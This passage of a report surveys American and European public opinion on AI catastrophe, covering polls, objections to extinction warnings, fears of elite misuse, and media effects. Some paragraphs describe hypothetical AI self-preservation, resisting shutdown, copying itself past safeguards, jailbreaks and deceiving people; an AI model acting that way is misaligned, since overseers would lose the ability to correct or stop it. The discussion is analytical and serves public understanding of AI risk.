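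The evidence for a fear of losing control comes from a later stage, after participants had read the views of at least five influencers. The researchers asked them to imagine looking back from ten years in the future and say what they wished "we" had spent money on. Each participant chose one statement from each of ten random pairs, drawn from a list of 40 based on what the influencers had said. Keeping AI under human oversight came third, preventing AI from destroying humanity came sixth, and preventing a few people from gathering power through AI came ninth. Not using AI to develop new pathogens came 34th. So people seldom brought up a loss of control themselves but ranked it high once they saw it on a list, much as more Britons picked AI from a list of extinction risks than named it unprompted. People might also want oversight whether they feared a rebel, a genie or an indifferent machine.

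A German study, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, compared how the public and 119 academics who worked on AI rated 71 statements about the next ten years. Each person rated a random 15 of them, so each statement had ratings from roughly 230 members of the public and 25 experts. Overall, the experts thought the statements were more likely to come true, with an average rating of 25 on a scale from −100 to +100, compared with 13 for the public. But the public rated "AI will destroy humanity" and "AI can no longer be controlled by humans" as more likely than the experts did. The experts expected more from AI in health than the public did, and they also thought it more likely that AI would favour certain groups of people.

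The public may have rated destruction higher than the experts did because it believes in a runaway machine that specialists dismiss. Uncertainty could also explain the gap. The public's average ratings varied much less from statement to statement than the experts' did. If people who are unsure mark most statements near the middle, they will rate the least likely events higher than experts do and the most likely ones lower, even with no particular belief about runaway machines. Both effects may be at work. The higher rating also doesn't mean that the public thought destruction was likely.

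When judging whether a development would be good or bad overall, the experts also gave its benefits about three times as much weight as its risks, while the public gave them about twice as much. *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* (Petrova, 2026) adds that members of the public were quicker than experts to put autonomous systems, such as ones that make political decisions or direct wars, into a single category of severe threat. That would make it hard for a rating scale to distinguish fear of a resentful machine from fear of an indifferent one, because people would be reacting to the machine's autonomy rather than its motive.

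The study collected quick impressions in early 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out. Its experts were mostly academics in Germany, and some described their knowledge of AI as basic. They do not represent AI safety researchers. The study is better evidence of how far apart the two groups were at the time than of what either believes now.

### Why people rejected the extinction warning in 2023

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published a one-sentence statement that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Most Americans agreed with it. To learn why others did not, Rethink Priorities asked a new sample of 1,101 Americans, recruited through Prolific, to explain their answers. It sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed (about 31%) under headings, and a single comment could count under several. It did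 not formally analyse comments from people who agreed or had no opinion.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | 123 |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | 80 |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | 74 |
| AI will stay under our control | 8.8% | 30 |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% | 30 |
| AI is not capable of it | 5.0% | 17 |
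| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | 10 |
| AI has no physical form | 0.6% | 2 |

The percentages refer only to people who disagreed, so each objection was less common in the whole sample than they suggest. The 80 people who wrote that AI would not cause extinction were about 7% of the sample. Others may have thought the same without writing it down. Rethink Priorities did not weight the results to match the population, and it warned that people may give reasons they thought of only after making up their minds.

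The most common objection was about how AI ranks against other risks. The statement mentioned pandemics and nuclear war, and many people replied that AI was not in the same class. Others brought up climate change, which the statement left out. Respondents below the median age gave this kind of answer more often than older ones (43.3% against 27.8%). Someone who objects to the comparison because they rank nuclear war higher may still want strict rules for AI.

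People who answered "not yet" were judging the AI of 2023. One pointed out that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, could not take dictation reliably. Another remembered writing a school or college paper on the dangers of AI in 1984 and noted that nothing had come of them in 39 years. AI has become far more capable since 2023, so some of these people might answer differently today. The argument was incomplete even then, because the fact that a machine cannot do harm now is reassuring only if we will notice when it can and still have time to act. Rethink Priorities was struck by how many people did not address this. Some podcast guests did, arguing that developers will build advanced AI gradually and add safeguards as they learn. Nine others expected the technology to improve faster than the safeguards.

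Few of the people who disagreed dismissed the danger as science fiction, although films are an obvious source of the rebellion picture. More of them seem to have pictured a machine like those in films and explained why no real machine could be like it. They wrote that computers have no emotions, consciousness or bodies, that they do only what a programmer tells them, and that somebody can always turn them off.

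### Four reassurances, tested against three pictures

Each of these reassurances answers some pictures of catastrophe better than others.

| Reassurance | Against rebellion | Against the literal genie | Against indifference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It has no feelings, so it has no motive" | Strong: without resentment there is no revolt | No force: obedience needs no motive | Little force: an aim is enough |
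| "It only does what it is programmed to do" | Strong, if true | Describes the danger | Denies what the picture assumes |
| "It has no body" | Rules out armies of robots, at most | No force if it controls equipment | Weak if it can act through networks or people |
| "We can switch it off" | Depends on who moves first | Strong, if someone notices in time | Weak: staying on serves its aim |

A respondent to Rethink Priorities thought AI unlikely to have any reason to take over, because AI systems "don't experience actual emotion". This is a nearly decisive objection to the picture of a machine that resents its servitude. But it doesn't apply to the literal-genie version of the blackout, which involved no feelings, or to the indifferent system, which did not need to dislike the people whose electricity it took.

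Koçak and colleagues found a more careful version in six chains from five podcast guests. People seek dominance and fear death because natural selection favoured ancestors who did. Engineers design AI, so it has no such drives unless they put them in. Unlike the point about feelings, this argument bears on indifference, because it implies that an AI system would not try to preserve itself. Defenders of the indifference picture reply that self-preservation can be a means to an end. A chess program protects its king without any fear of death, because it cannot win otherwise. The two sides therefore disagree about what kind of systems developers will build. Survival might be very useful to a program that pursues a goal for months, but is of little use to one that answers one question and stops. One guest took roughly this position, saying that whether an AI system tries to preserve itself depends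 on how people design it.

The reassurance about programming is that a machine can do only what its programmers tell it to, so it cannot rebel. But in the literal-genie picture, perfect obedience is what makes the machine dangerous, because it will carry out even a mistaken order. A person who moves from the rebellion picture to the literal-genie picture can keep the same belief about machines and now find it frightening.

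The belief answers the worry about indifference only if it is true. Developers of modern AI write programs, but they do not write a rule for each thing the system does. They train it on examples and feedback, and it forms its own ways of producing the results that training rewards. Koçak and colleagues identify design versus emergence as the central division in the debate about existential risk. Optimists tend to see AI as an artefact whose behaviour its makers can foresee and control, while pessimists tend to see a process whose abilities and failures go beyond what its makers can foresee. One lay respondent argued for design by pointing out that companies already make their chatbots filter out illegal and sexual content. Pessimists on the podcast cited the failures of such controls, including jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a system's safeguards. Both sides are right about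 the facts, since companies have a good deal of control over what their systems do, but not complete control. They disagree about whether the remaining gap will matter more as systems grow more capable.

Only two of the 342 people wrote that AI could do no harm without a physical form. Their argument fits the rebellions in films, where machines have metal hands and carry guns. In the blackout, the system needed no body because it already controlled the circuit breakers. The AI in Carro and Lagnado's story hacked bank accounts from inside a computer. A system with no equipment of its own could also pay people to act for it, or deceive them into doing so.

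A more serious objection to predictions of extinction is that AI depends on the physical world. One podcast guest argued that AI could not yet maintain or reproduce itself without power stations, factories and the people who run them, so if it brought down civilisation it would go down too, and some humans would survive. This is a reason to doubt that AI will kill everyone, but AI could still kill a great many people. This dependence would deter only a system that wanted to survive and understood what it depended on, and a literal genie following a bad order might do neither.

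The last reassurance came from a respondent who admitted to not understanding AI well and wondered why the computer running a dangerous system "cannot just be shut off". Four podcast guests also relied on human oversight and an off switch. Stories of rebellion usually assume that the machines have already disabled the switch, but a human who acts first should win. The switch works best against the literal genie, because that system is not trying to resist. An engineer can stop it if someone sees the harm coming and the machine has not already finished, but Wiener worried that it would have finished by then.

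The off switch is least dependable against an indifferent machine, which has a reason to stay on and can do so without fighting anyone. Ten guests described systems that improve or copy themselves and get past the safeguards, and turning off one computer does not stop a copy running on another. Even a system that doesn't try to escape can be hard to turn off if people have come to rely on it. The engineers in the blackout could have disconnected the AI in minutes, but they would then have had no way to run the grid unless the operator had kept manual controls and staff who knew how to use them.

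## Pictures in which people are the danger

More Americans worried about people using AI than about AI acting by itself, whether pollsters made them choose between the two dangers or asked about each one separately. Many seem to have in mind a person who wants the harm to happen, and an off switch is no protection if that person is in charge of it.

### Machines or people

Quinnipiac University published its poll on 30 September 2026, shortly after public warnings about rogue AI agents, when fear of AI acting on its own should have been unusually high. Headlines reported that 73% of the adults polled were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned). Another 14% were not so concerned, and 11% were not concerned at all. But when asked to choose which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI and 33% chose autonomous agents.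 Another 2% volunteered that there would be no harm to humanity, and 12% gave no opinion.

The 73% and the 52% add up to 125%, so at least a quarter of all adults must have been concerned about AI threatening human survival and still more worried about people than about autonomous agents. Some of them may have been picturing people as the threat when they answered the survival question, which left open who or what would be responsible. They could have been thinking of an engineered plague, or of generals fighting a war with drones.

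The choice also mixes how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Someone who thinks a runaway system would be far deadlier can still choose humans, because people already use AI for fraud and fake videos.

Human users were also the more common worry when CBS News asked about the two dangers separately, in a poll published on 18 September, so the order doesn't depend on making people choose. A majority worried about each danger, so some people must have held both fears. CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 47% favoured slowing down, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

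Only 3% of Quinnipiac's respondents had a lot of trust in the people who run AI companies, and 21% had some, while 29% did not have much and 45% had none. This fits the elite-misuse picture, but it also fits a fear of losing control of AI, because someone who distrusts AI executives may expect them to seize power or to build something they cannot control. The remedies that Quinnipiac tested would address either fear. 91% of respondents thought it important for the country to establish guardrails for AI, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development.

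### Which people?

The "humans" in Quinnipiac's question could be executives, generals or terrorists. A few other questions point to one group or another.

In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked whether the people or organisations leading AI development represented the respondent's interests. Just 5% said yes, 47% said no, and 46% did not know enough to say. In April 2025 the figures were 5%, 37% and 54%, so the undecided share fell and only the "no" share rose. Both this question and the one in the May CBS News poll, in which most Americans said AI companies wanted more power for themselves, were about motives and not about disaster.

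The best source on fear of bad actors is *AI Crosstabs* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters conducted on 10 and 11 June by the AI Policy Institute, which favours stricter AI rules. The survey also included a statement about losing control of AI, so the two fears can be compared among the same people.

| Position | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is a serious risk of losing control of AI, and Congress should address it | 84% | 87% | 82% | 82% |
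| Keeping AI from America's enemies matters more than developers' freedom to innovate | 71% | 77% | 74% | 63% |
| Companies should have to run safety tests, including for misuse by bad actors | 71% | 72% | 72% | 69% |
| The government should restrict sharing AI with China, Russia and other adversaries | 64% | 61% | 72% | 59% |

With about 350 people from each party, a gap of five points could easily be chance. Democrats and Republicans differed by more than that only on the question about China and Russia, where Republicans were 11 points more in favour. Fear of losing control and fear of bad actors were common in both parties.

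The percentages in the first row and the last two are not comparable as measures of fear. Voters saw arguments for and against the tests and the export restrictions, but they saw no counterargument to the statement about losing control, and people tend to agree with a statement when they have no alternative. The question about America's enemies has a different problem, because it combined keeping AI from enemies with "maintaining America's strategic advantage", and the only other option was freedom for AI developers. A voter who cared little about foreign enemies but disliked AI companies had good reason to choose the option about enemies.

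Judging by a separate poll, people seem less worried about rivalry with China than we might infer from the 71%. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on a survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. About half of American adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to promote technological innovation, and slightly fewer said the same of competing with China. About eight in ten said the same of keeping AI under human control.

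### "A rich and powerful elite"

The most direct test of the elite-misuse picture is a survey of almost 6,200 Americans by the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group. *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) describes the survey, which combined a national sample with extra respondents from six states, five of them Republican. Voters saw statements about AI from five public figures, in random order and with the names removed.

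In one statement, Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, said that AI works "against the working man, his liberty and his worth", that it "is operating to install a rich and powerful elite", and that it undermines America and its most cherished ideals. Nationally, 44% of voters agreed. More voters, 60%, agreed with Pope Leo XIV that those who build AI must cultivate "moral discernment" so that their systems reflect justice, solidarity and reverence for life. The three statements more favorable to AI came from people in or close to the industry.

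| Speaker | Gist of the statement | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | AI will speed up science and greatly improve life | 38% | 18% |
| David Sacks, investor and White House adviser | Cut red tape so that American companies win | 35% | 21% |
| Marc Andreessen, venture capitalist | AI may be civilisation's best creation, and developing it is a moral duty | 32% | 31% |

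Toscano and Stone report that Hawley's statement and the Pope's had the highest net agreement, which is the share who agreed minus the share who disagreed. Altman's net agreement was 20 points, so Hawley's must have been higher. That means fewer than 24% disagreed with Hawley and at least 32% neither agreed nor disagreed. Many more voters agreed with the senator than disagreed, but those who agreed were not a majority.

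Hawley's wording is heavily loaded and makes several claims at once. A truck driver who expects to lose his job to AI might agree because of the "working man" without having any view about elites, and hardly anyone is against "our most cherished ideals". The statement also doesn't describe a catastrophe, since a country can have a rich and powerful elite for centuries without collapsing. Hawley says AI is installing the elite, but a listener could take AI to be either a tool of the rich or a force with its own purpose. The 44% is therefore good evidence that populist hostility to AI appeals to many voters, but only rough evidence of how many picture an elite takeover.

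The institute has a position in this debate, having repeatedly warned against pre-emption, a federal measure to stop states from regulating AI. Toscano and Stone say they worded their questions as neutrally as possible, and some respondents complained that the survey was biased in favour of the industry. But neutral questions elsewhere in the survey don't offset the use of a politician's rhetoric in this one. A better question would state only that AI will let a small group of rich people take control of the country, and include the opposite view.

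### Four versions of the elite

People who fear that the powerful will misuse AI disagree about who the powerful are, and often name a group their political side already distrusted. Four versions of this fear are common in American politics, each with its own remedies.

In the first picture, the danger comes from billionaires and their companies. On the left, Common Dreams, a progressive news site, ran a headline that combined a poll about AI ending humanity with accusations of industry "corruption". It quoted Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator, who wanted to "pump the brakes" until the country had mandatory safeguards and a thorough testing regime. On the right, Hawley blames much the same people and companies in his statement, and Toscano and Stone point out that the White House adviser shaping federal AI policy was himself a billionaire AI investor. Both sides want the government to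 restrain the companies. In the institute's survey, about 80% wanted Congress to make AI companies legally liable for harms to children, and 62% wanted states to be free to regulate how people use AI at home and in business.

In the second version, the government is the danger. A secret police force once needed thousands of informers and clerks, some of whom might refuse an order or leak it. AI that reads messages and recognises faces could do their work without doing either. The remedies are limits on what agencies may collect, courts that enforce those limits, and perhaps companies that refuse to sell the tools. YouGov (2026) reported in March that many Americans think AI companies should be able to limit how the US military uses their tools. Here a company protects the public from the government, which reverses their roles in the first version.

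Answers to the AI Policy Institute's poll hint that this depends on who is in office. In one question, the institute told respondents that the government was already working with companies so that its experts could test their models, and that critics feared too much government influence. Support for this testing was 56% among Democrats and 65% among Republicans. Another question didn't mention that fear and offered a choice between voluntary and compulsory government reviews; 70% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans chose compulsory ones. The questions differ in several ways, but in June 2026 "the government" meant the Trump administration, and some Democrats may have been reluctant to give it more influence over AI.

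In the third version, which is common among conservatives, the elite is progressive and works in Silicon Valley. Its engineers train chatbots to favour liberal opinions, and as people come to rely on chatbots for news and schooling, a few companies gain control over what a whole country believes. The harm is gradual and nonviolent. The proposed remedy is political neutrality. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. But someone has to decide what counts as neutral, and if officials decide, people who fear the state will see the remedy as another way to control what people believe.

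The fourth version is about China, and it includes both elite and bad-actor misuse. If Chinese officials use AI to control their own citizens, that is elite misuse. If they use it against the United States, that is bad-actor misuse by a hostile state, which is the form that dominates the American debate. One remedy is to keep the technology from them through export controls and better security. Another is to stay ahead by building faster, as Sacks proposes in his statement. Ortutay and Sanders report that Trump has resisted a slowdown because China might gain an advantage. Building faster means giving American AI companies more money and fewer rules, which is the opposite of what people who fear those companies want.

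Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that eight in ten Americans want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. That would not address any of the four dangers, because in each of them AI is already under human control and the problem is who controls it. Americans also have no clear favourite for that role. Ortutay and Sanders found that few think either major party has an advantage in handling AI, and 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of it. When Fox News (2026) asked registered voters in April which party would do better, 51% said the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error.

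### What AI researchers worry about

AI researchers also name misuse as their main worry far more often than extinction. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries. The survey asked them an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and the team sorted 3,718 answers by hand. Existential risk came up in 3.4% of the answers, while nearly a quarter mentioned at least one of four categories of concern about how people use AI.

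That quarter includes a good deal that nobody would call an attack.

| Heading | Share of answers | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | Deliberate harm by criminals or members of the public |
| Misuse | 9.9% | Incorrect or inappropriate use |
| Overuse | 3.3% | Relying on AI too much, or using it where it is not needed |
| Uncritical use | 3.0% | Blind trust or carelessness |

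These add up to more than a quarter because an answer could come under several headings. A terrorist belongs under the first heading and a doctor who trusts a faulty diagnosis under the last, though they have little in common except being human. Karanam notes that few respondents explained what kind of misuse they meant, and that people who debate AI policy often use the word "misuse" without defining it. The example she gives for malicious use shows the problem, because it lists bad actors, armed forces and profit-hungry corporations together, although the heading's definition mentions only criminals and members of the public.

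Worries about elites were spread over three categories: concentration of power (3.9% of answers), the pursuit of profit (3.2%) and the conduct of technology companies (2.1%). At most 9.2% of answers therefore raised any of them. Aligning AI with human values or controlling it came up in 4.0%, and at most 7.4% mentioned either this or existential risk. Researchers therefore named elites and runaway machines about equally often. Misuse came up far more often because the word covers a very broad range of behaviour.

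Karanam presents the results as a correction to media hype about extinction. Few researchers regarded extinction as their greatest worry, but that doesn't show that the rest dismissed it. The question asked what worried them most, so someone who answered fraud could also have been worried about extinction. The sample also included researchers from every branch of AI, most of whom do not study its dangers. The survey dates from 2025 at the latest, before the warnings of September 2026.

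### Rivals or companions

Most voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll expressed both a fear of misuse and a fear of the machines themselves, which suggests that one fear does not displace the other. In the poll, 84% agreed that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI, and 71% put keeping it from America's enemies first, so at least 55% must have given both answers. The same calculation gives minimums of 64% among Democrats, 56% among Republicans and 45% among independents. The wording of the two questions inflates these figures, but even a large correction would leave many people with both fears.

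The Institute for Family Studies came closer to a fair comparison by asking about the same penalty for several kinds of harm. If an AI system gave instructions to a terrorist, 70% of voters wanted major fines or other penalties for the company that made it. If a system went rogue and shut down a power plant, 69% did, but only 43% did if it gave a student wrong answers, so people were not agreeing to punish companies for everything. The power-plant case is close to the blackout in which an AI system acted on an aim of its own, and voters still held the company responsible. The two fears can also be part of one story, in which executives rush a product out for profit and then lose control of it.

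Some people dismiss the danger of AI acting on its own because they think the real danger is people misusing it. In Karanam's table, the example of malicious use comes from a researcher who wrote, "I am not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself", and blamed people who use much stupider AI for their own benefit. People who think this way may see talk of runaway AI as a distraction from the companies that profit from AI. It is unclear how common this view is among the public, because pollsters seldom ask whether one danger makes people doubt another.

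The fears conflict more openly when a measure against one could worsen another. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 78% of voters preferred guardrails against both AI-made bioweapons and AI escaping control to no regulation of AI systems, with support at 74% or more among Democrats, Republicans and independents. The pollsters then asked about shared international safety standards, telling voters that supporters wanted protection from cyberattacks, bioweapons and loss of control, while opponents feared giving foreign governments influence as adversaries like China pressed ahead without restrictions. Only 55% supported the standards, and 26% opposed them. Among Republicans, 49% were in favor and 33% opposed, although 82% had agreed that there was a serious risk of losing control.

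## What fiction and news contribute

Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, so people's pictures of one draw heavily on what they have watched and read. The research suggests that films shape what people can imagine more than what they expect. A single news article can measurably change people's opinions, at least when they are surveyed within a few minutes of reading it.

### How cultivation works

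Cultivation is the theory that long exposure to media shifts people's beliefs towards what the media portray. George Gerbner and Larry Gross proposed it in the 1970s to explain the influence of television. Many programmes repeat the same kind of portrayal, and heavy viewers see it far more often than light viewers do. They therefore recall examples easily when judging how common or likely something is, and may not consider that most of those examples came from fiction. Someone who watches a lot of crime drama might overestimate the chance of being attacked in the street.

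Researchers call a change in what people think is likely first-order cultivation, and a change in their attitudes second-order cultivation. Suppose someone watches thirty films about robot uprisings. If their estimate of the chance of an uprising rises from 2% to 10%, that is a first-order effect. If their estimate stays at 2% but they now feel uneasy around humanoid robots and want the government to ban them, that is a second-order effect. A survey question about likelihood can detect only the first kind, while answers to "How concerned are you?" mix the two.

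Later researchers narrowed the theory from television as a whole to particular genres, because what viewers learn about robots depends on which programmes they watch. They also began to measure how absorbed people become in a story, since absorbed viewers are less likely to question it.

*Media cultivation of public outlooks on artificial general intelligence* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies cultivation theory to AI that could match people at all kinds of mental tasks. The researchers describe "diverging cognitive and emotional pathways" for news and entertainment, which suggests that a single measure of media use would mix different influences.

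A February 2024 survey of 1,015 American adults found a similar difference in views of two technologies that do not yet exist. It asked about uploading human minds to computers and about terraforming, or making other planets habitable. People who watched more science fiction were more supportive of both (coefficients of 0.31 for mind uploading and 0.16 for terraforming, with support measured from 0 to 4). They were slightly more likely to expect terraforming to happen, but not clearly more likely to expect mind uploading. People who followed more science and technology news were both more supportive of each technology and more likely to expect it, with larger coefficients (about 0.4 for support and 0.3 for expectations).

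People who watched more science fiction were more enthusiastic about these technologies, even though the genre often makes them look sinister. In one episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, for example, a man keeps uploaded minds as servants. The researchers suggest that even a menacing story can make a technology vivid and exciting. But people who already like new technology may choose to watch more science fiction, and a one-time survey cannot rule that out. Brewer and colleagues (2022) found that following technology news predicted change in support for AI itself, while watching science fiction was related to such change only under certain conditions.

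### Films as templates

Some of the most detailed evidence of how people use films to think about AI comes from *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026), a study based on interviews in Budapest with 60 university students aged 19 to 23. Half the interviews took place between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and half between October 2024 and February 2025. The study excluded students of science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and anyone who worked in IT. Interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad future involving robots and AI, and a good one, whether or not the student thought either was likely. They asked separately what the student expected to happen.

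The students had little trouble imagining the bad future. For many, the first image came from *The Terminator*. About a third used a film as shorthand for a whole scenario, including one who answered only "Like the Matrix!" Another described a civil war between humans and robots, with everything in flames, and thought it probably came from a film whose title he didn't know. Common themes included uprisings, machine dictatorships, and people becoming unnecessary or cut off from one another.

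The students' good futures were much vaguer than their bad ones. They imagined better health care and education, robots that wash the dishes, and homes controlled by voice. The most common theme was an easier life. Only a few students mentioned a film with anything hopeful in it. Vicsek and Pinter use the term "AI futures imagination gap" for this difference between bad futures that were radically different worlds and good ones that mostly resembled the present.

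Hardly any of the students expected the films to come true. Two thought science fiction highly realistic, six thought it entirely unrealistic, and most of the rest thought it greatly exaggerated something partly true. The students tended to place the darkest scenarios 100 to 200 years away. They therefore used the films as templates for plots and characters rather than as forecasts. If this is cultivation, its first-order effect is weak.

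Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction without prompting, although 45 said they did not like the genre. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Eight said science fiction had not influenced them, but seven of those eight had mentioned it unprompted.

This makes it hard to rely on what people say influences them. OpenAI's *R2 or T2?* describes a poll in which 42% of respondents said that on-screen portrayals of AI did not affect how they saw the real technology's development. Another 29% said the portrayals made them optimistic, and 28% said pessimistic. OpenAI has an interest in the subject, but the larger problem is that a person can sincerely report no effect and still think of *The Terminator* when asked to imagine a disaster.

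The interviews do not prove that films caused the imagination gap. The interviewers asked about robots and AI together, which tends to bring robot films to mind. Disasters may also be easier to describe than happiness, whatever the subject, because a disaster already has a plot. One student made a similar point, saying that a world where everyone is satisfied offers less drama. Interviews about the future of medicine or cities would have shown whether the gap is specific to AI.

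Vicsek and Pinter worry that people who cannot picture a good future will find it harder to work towards one. They recommend exercises in which a group agrees on a desirable future and then works out the steps that would lead to it. The worry is reasonable, but they did not test in their interviews whether students with vaguer hopes participated less in politics.

By 2024–25, students were drawing less on films and more on their own use of tools such as ChatGPT, and they talked more about misinformation and lost jobs. AI's rapid progress made the old films more believable to some of them, while a few had reacted against the films' gloom and become more positive about AI. Films can give people a picture of AI rebellion, but Vicsek and Pinter point out that people may also dismiss a serious warning because it sounds like a film plot.

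### Killer robots and science-fiction fans

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons call them "killer robots", and opponents of the ban accuse the campaigners of using film imagery to scare the public. The political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young tested whether this tactic works, and describe the results on the website Good Authority. They gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of popular films and series, including several about killer robots, and asked which ones they had seen. Half answered this before giving their views on the weapons, so that the films were fresh in their minds, and half answered it afterwards. Carpenter and Young also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" in the survey affected people's answers.

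Across the whole sample, neither the phrase nor the reminder of the films had a significant effect. People who had seen many science-fiction films were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and even more so if the film questions came first. But this held only for the keenest fans. When people explained their opposition in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical reasons.

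The order of the questions was random, so the stronger opposition among fans who had just thought about films is evidence that the reminder affected them. The link between the number of films people had seen and their view of the weapons is weaker evidence, because people who distrust machines may enjoy films that fit their view. The fans were also a small part of the sample, and effects found only in a small group often disappear when someone repeats the study.

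The experiment counts against the idea that a frightening phrase or a mention of *The Terminator* can turn the general public against a technology. It provides less evidence about the influence of growing up with such stories. Almost every American knows what a killer robot is, so a reminder adds little, and researchers have no comparison group of Americans who have never come across the idea.

### What one article can do

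News articles have had clearer effects in experiments. In May 2024, researchers randomly assigned a national sample of American adults to three groups. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI. One group then read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits, such as more accurate diagnosis and personalised teaching. Another read an article of similar length on AI's risks in the same areas of life, such as students no longer learning to write. The control group read only the definition. After exclusions, the benefits group had 829 people, the risks group 877 and the control group 1,330.

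All three groups then answered the same questions on scales from 1 to 7. The table gives the difference between each group of readers and the control group.

| Question | After the benefits article | After the risks article |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI be good for jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life? | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Do AI's benefits outweigh its risks? | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Do you support developing AI further? | +0.24 | −0.67 |
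| How important is federal regulation of AI? | No significant change | +0.21 |
| Should scientists understand the possible problems before releasing more AI? | No significant change | +0.31 |

On the first three questions, the risks article changed people's answers at least twice as much as the benefits article did. It also reduced their general trust in science by 0.22 points, while the benefits article had no significant effect on trust. The largest change, 0.80, is substantial for a few minutes' reading but is less than one point on a seven-point scale. Support for regulation changed much less than opinions of AI did, so making people gloomier about the technology did little to change the policy they wanted.

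There are some reasons for caution. The researchers published identical figures for the second and third questions, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. They also removed anyone who spent under 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article, so the remaining readers may have been more patient than the controls. Readers answered straight after finishing, so the experiment cannot show whether the effects lasted until the next day.

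The risks article also focused more on harm to schools, jobs and privacy than on the end of humanity. An earlier American experiment told some people, in one sentence, that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". Of those people, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of people who did not read the sentence. A full article with reasons and examples seems to affect opinion more than one alarming sentence does.

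Critics of AI journalism often object when reporters write that a system "thinks" or "decides", which might encourage readers to picture a machine with a will of its own. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two versions of seven or eight pages of explanatory writing. One version stated that nobody fully understands how large models "think and make the decisions they do", where the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The 718 Americans included in the analysis read about either language models or the recommendation systems that online shops and streaming services use. Across both subjects, the results favoured little or no difference between the versions, including on whether people might lose control of AI. This is evidence against a quick effect, but years of reading such language could still affect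 how people see AI.

In a separate condition, 97 people read published articles about severe risks from AI, one of which compared its potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards they had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The results were inconclusive on whether they became more worried about losing control of AI. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about control and testing before and after the reading, so part of any change in those answers could come from the questions. The result on AI's overall effect is more dependable because they asked that question in the same form both times.

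Neither experiment resembles how people usually follow the news. They see hopeful and frightening stories side by side and skip many of both, and much of the coverage is not about catastrophe. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, found that three leading American newspapers tended to be cautious about AI and gave more attention to everyday uses and current effects than to speculative futures. Their coverage was more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were its makers or sellers.

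### Who follows which outlets

If news can change opinions, people on the left and right might fear different things partly because they follow different news. Pew Research Center (2025) found that Democrats were more likely than Republicans to use and trust the main television networks, CNN, public broadcasters and the *New York Times*. Republicans were more likely to use and trust Fox News, Joe Rogan's podcast and several smaller conservative outlets.

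The difference is greatest at the ends of the political spectrum. Pew Research Center's *News source use varies widely across the political typology groups* sorts Americans into nine groups by their political values and reports what share of each group regularly gets news from particular sources. The figures for four of these groups show the range.

| Group | Fox News | CNN | *New York Times* | Joe Rogan |
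|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leftward Progressives | 4% | 36% | 41% | 1% |
| Tuned-Out Middle | 42% | 35% | 9% | 6% |
| Unconventional Right | 48% | 24% | 12% | 18% |
| No Apologies Right | 73% | 9% | 4% | 42% |
| All adults | 38% | 33% | 19% | 12% |

The audiences look less separate when people are divided only by party. CECE's *Assessing Patterns of Changing Media Diets in the US* describes a YouGov survey of 1,500 adults in late 2025, in which 56% of Republicans and 20% of Democrats got news from Fox, while 19% of Republicans and 47% of Democrats got news from CNN. So about a fifth of each party used the channel usually associated with the other. But people don't necessarily trust the outlets they use, and YouGov's *Trust in media 2026* (2026) describes persistent partisan divides in trust.

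### What the outlets have said about AI danger

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) made the most systematic comparison in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*. They used a language model to sort the harms mentioned in 7,893 articles from 69 American outlets, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and took each outlet's political leaning from a rating website. Articles from right-wing outlets more often mentioned deliberate misuse of AI (43%, against 36% from left-wing outlets) and discrimination and toxic content (36%, against 25%). Articles from left-wing outlets more often mentioned economic and environmental harm (37%, against 26% from right-wing outlets). Misinformation was about equally common (22% on the left and 21% on the right).

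Right-wing and left-wing outlets both warned that people would misuse AI, but each side blamed its political opponents, a difference the categories don't show. Right-wing outlets warned that the government would "make AI woke" or use it to remove conservative ideas from the internet. Left-wing outlets warned that AI would spread extremist content and help conspiracy theorists make false claims about voter fraud.

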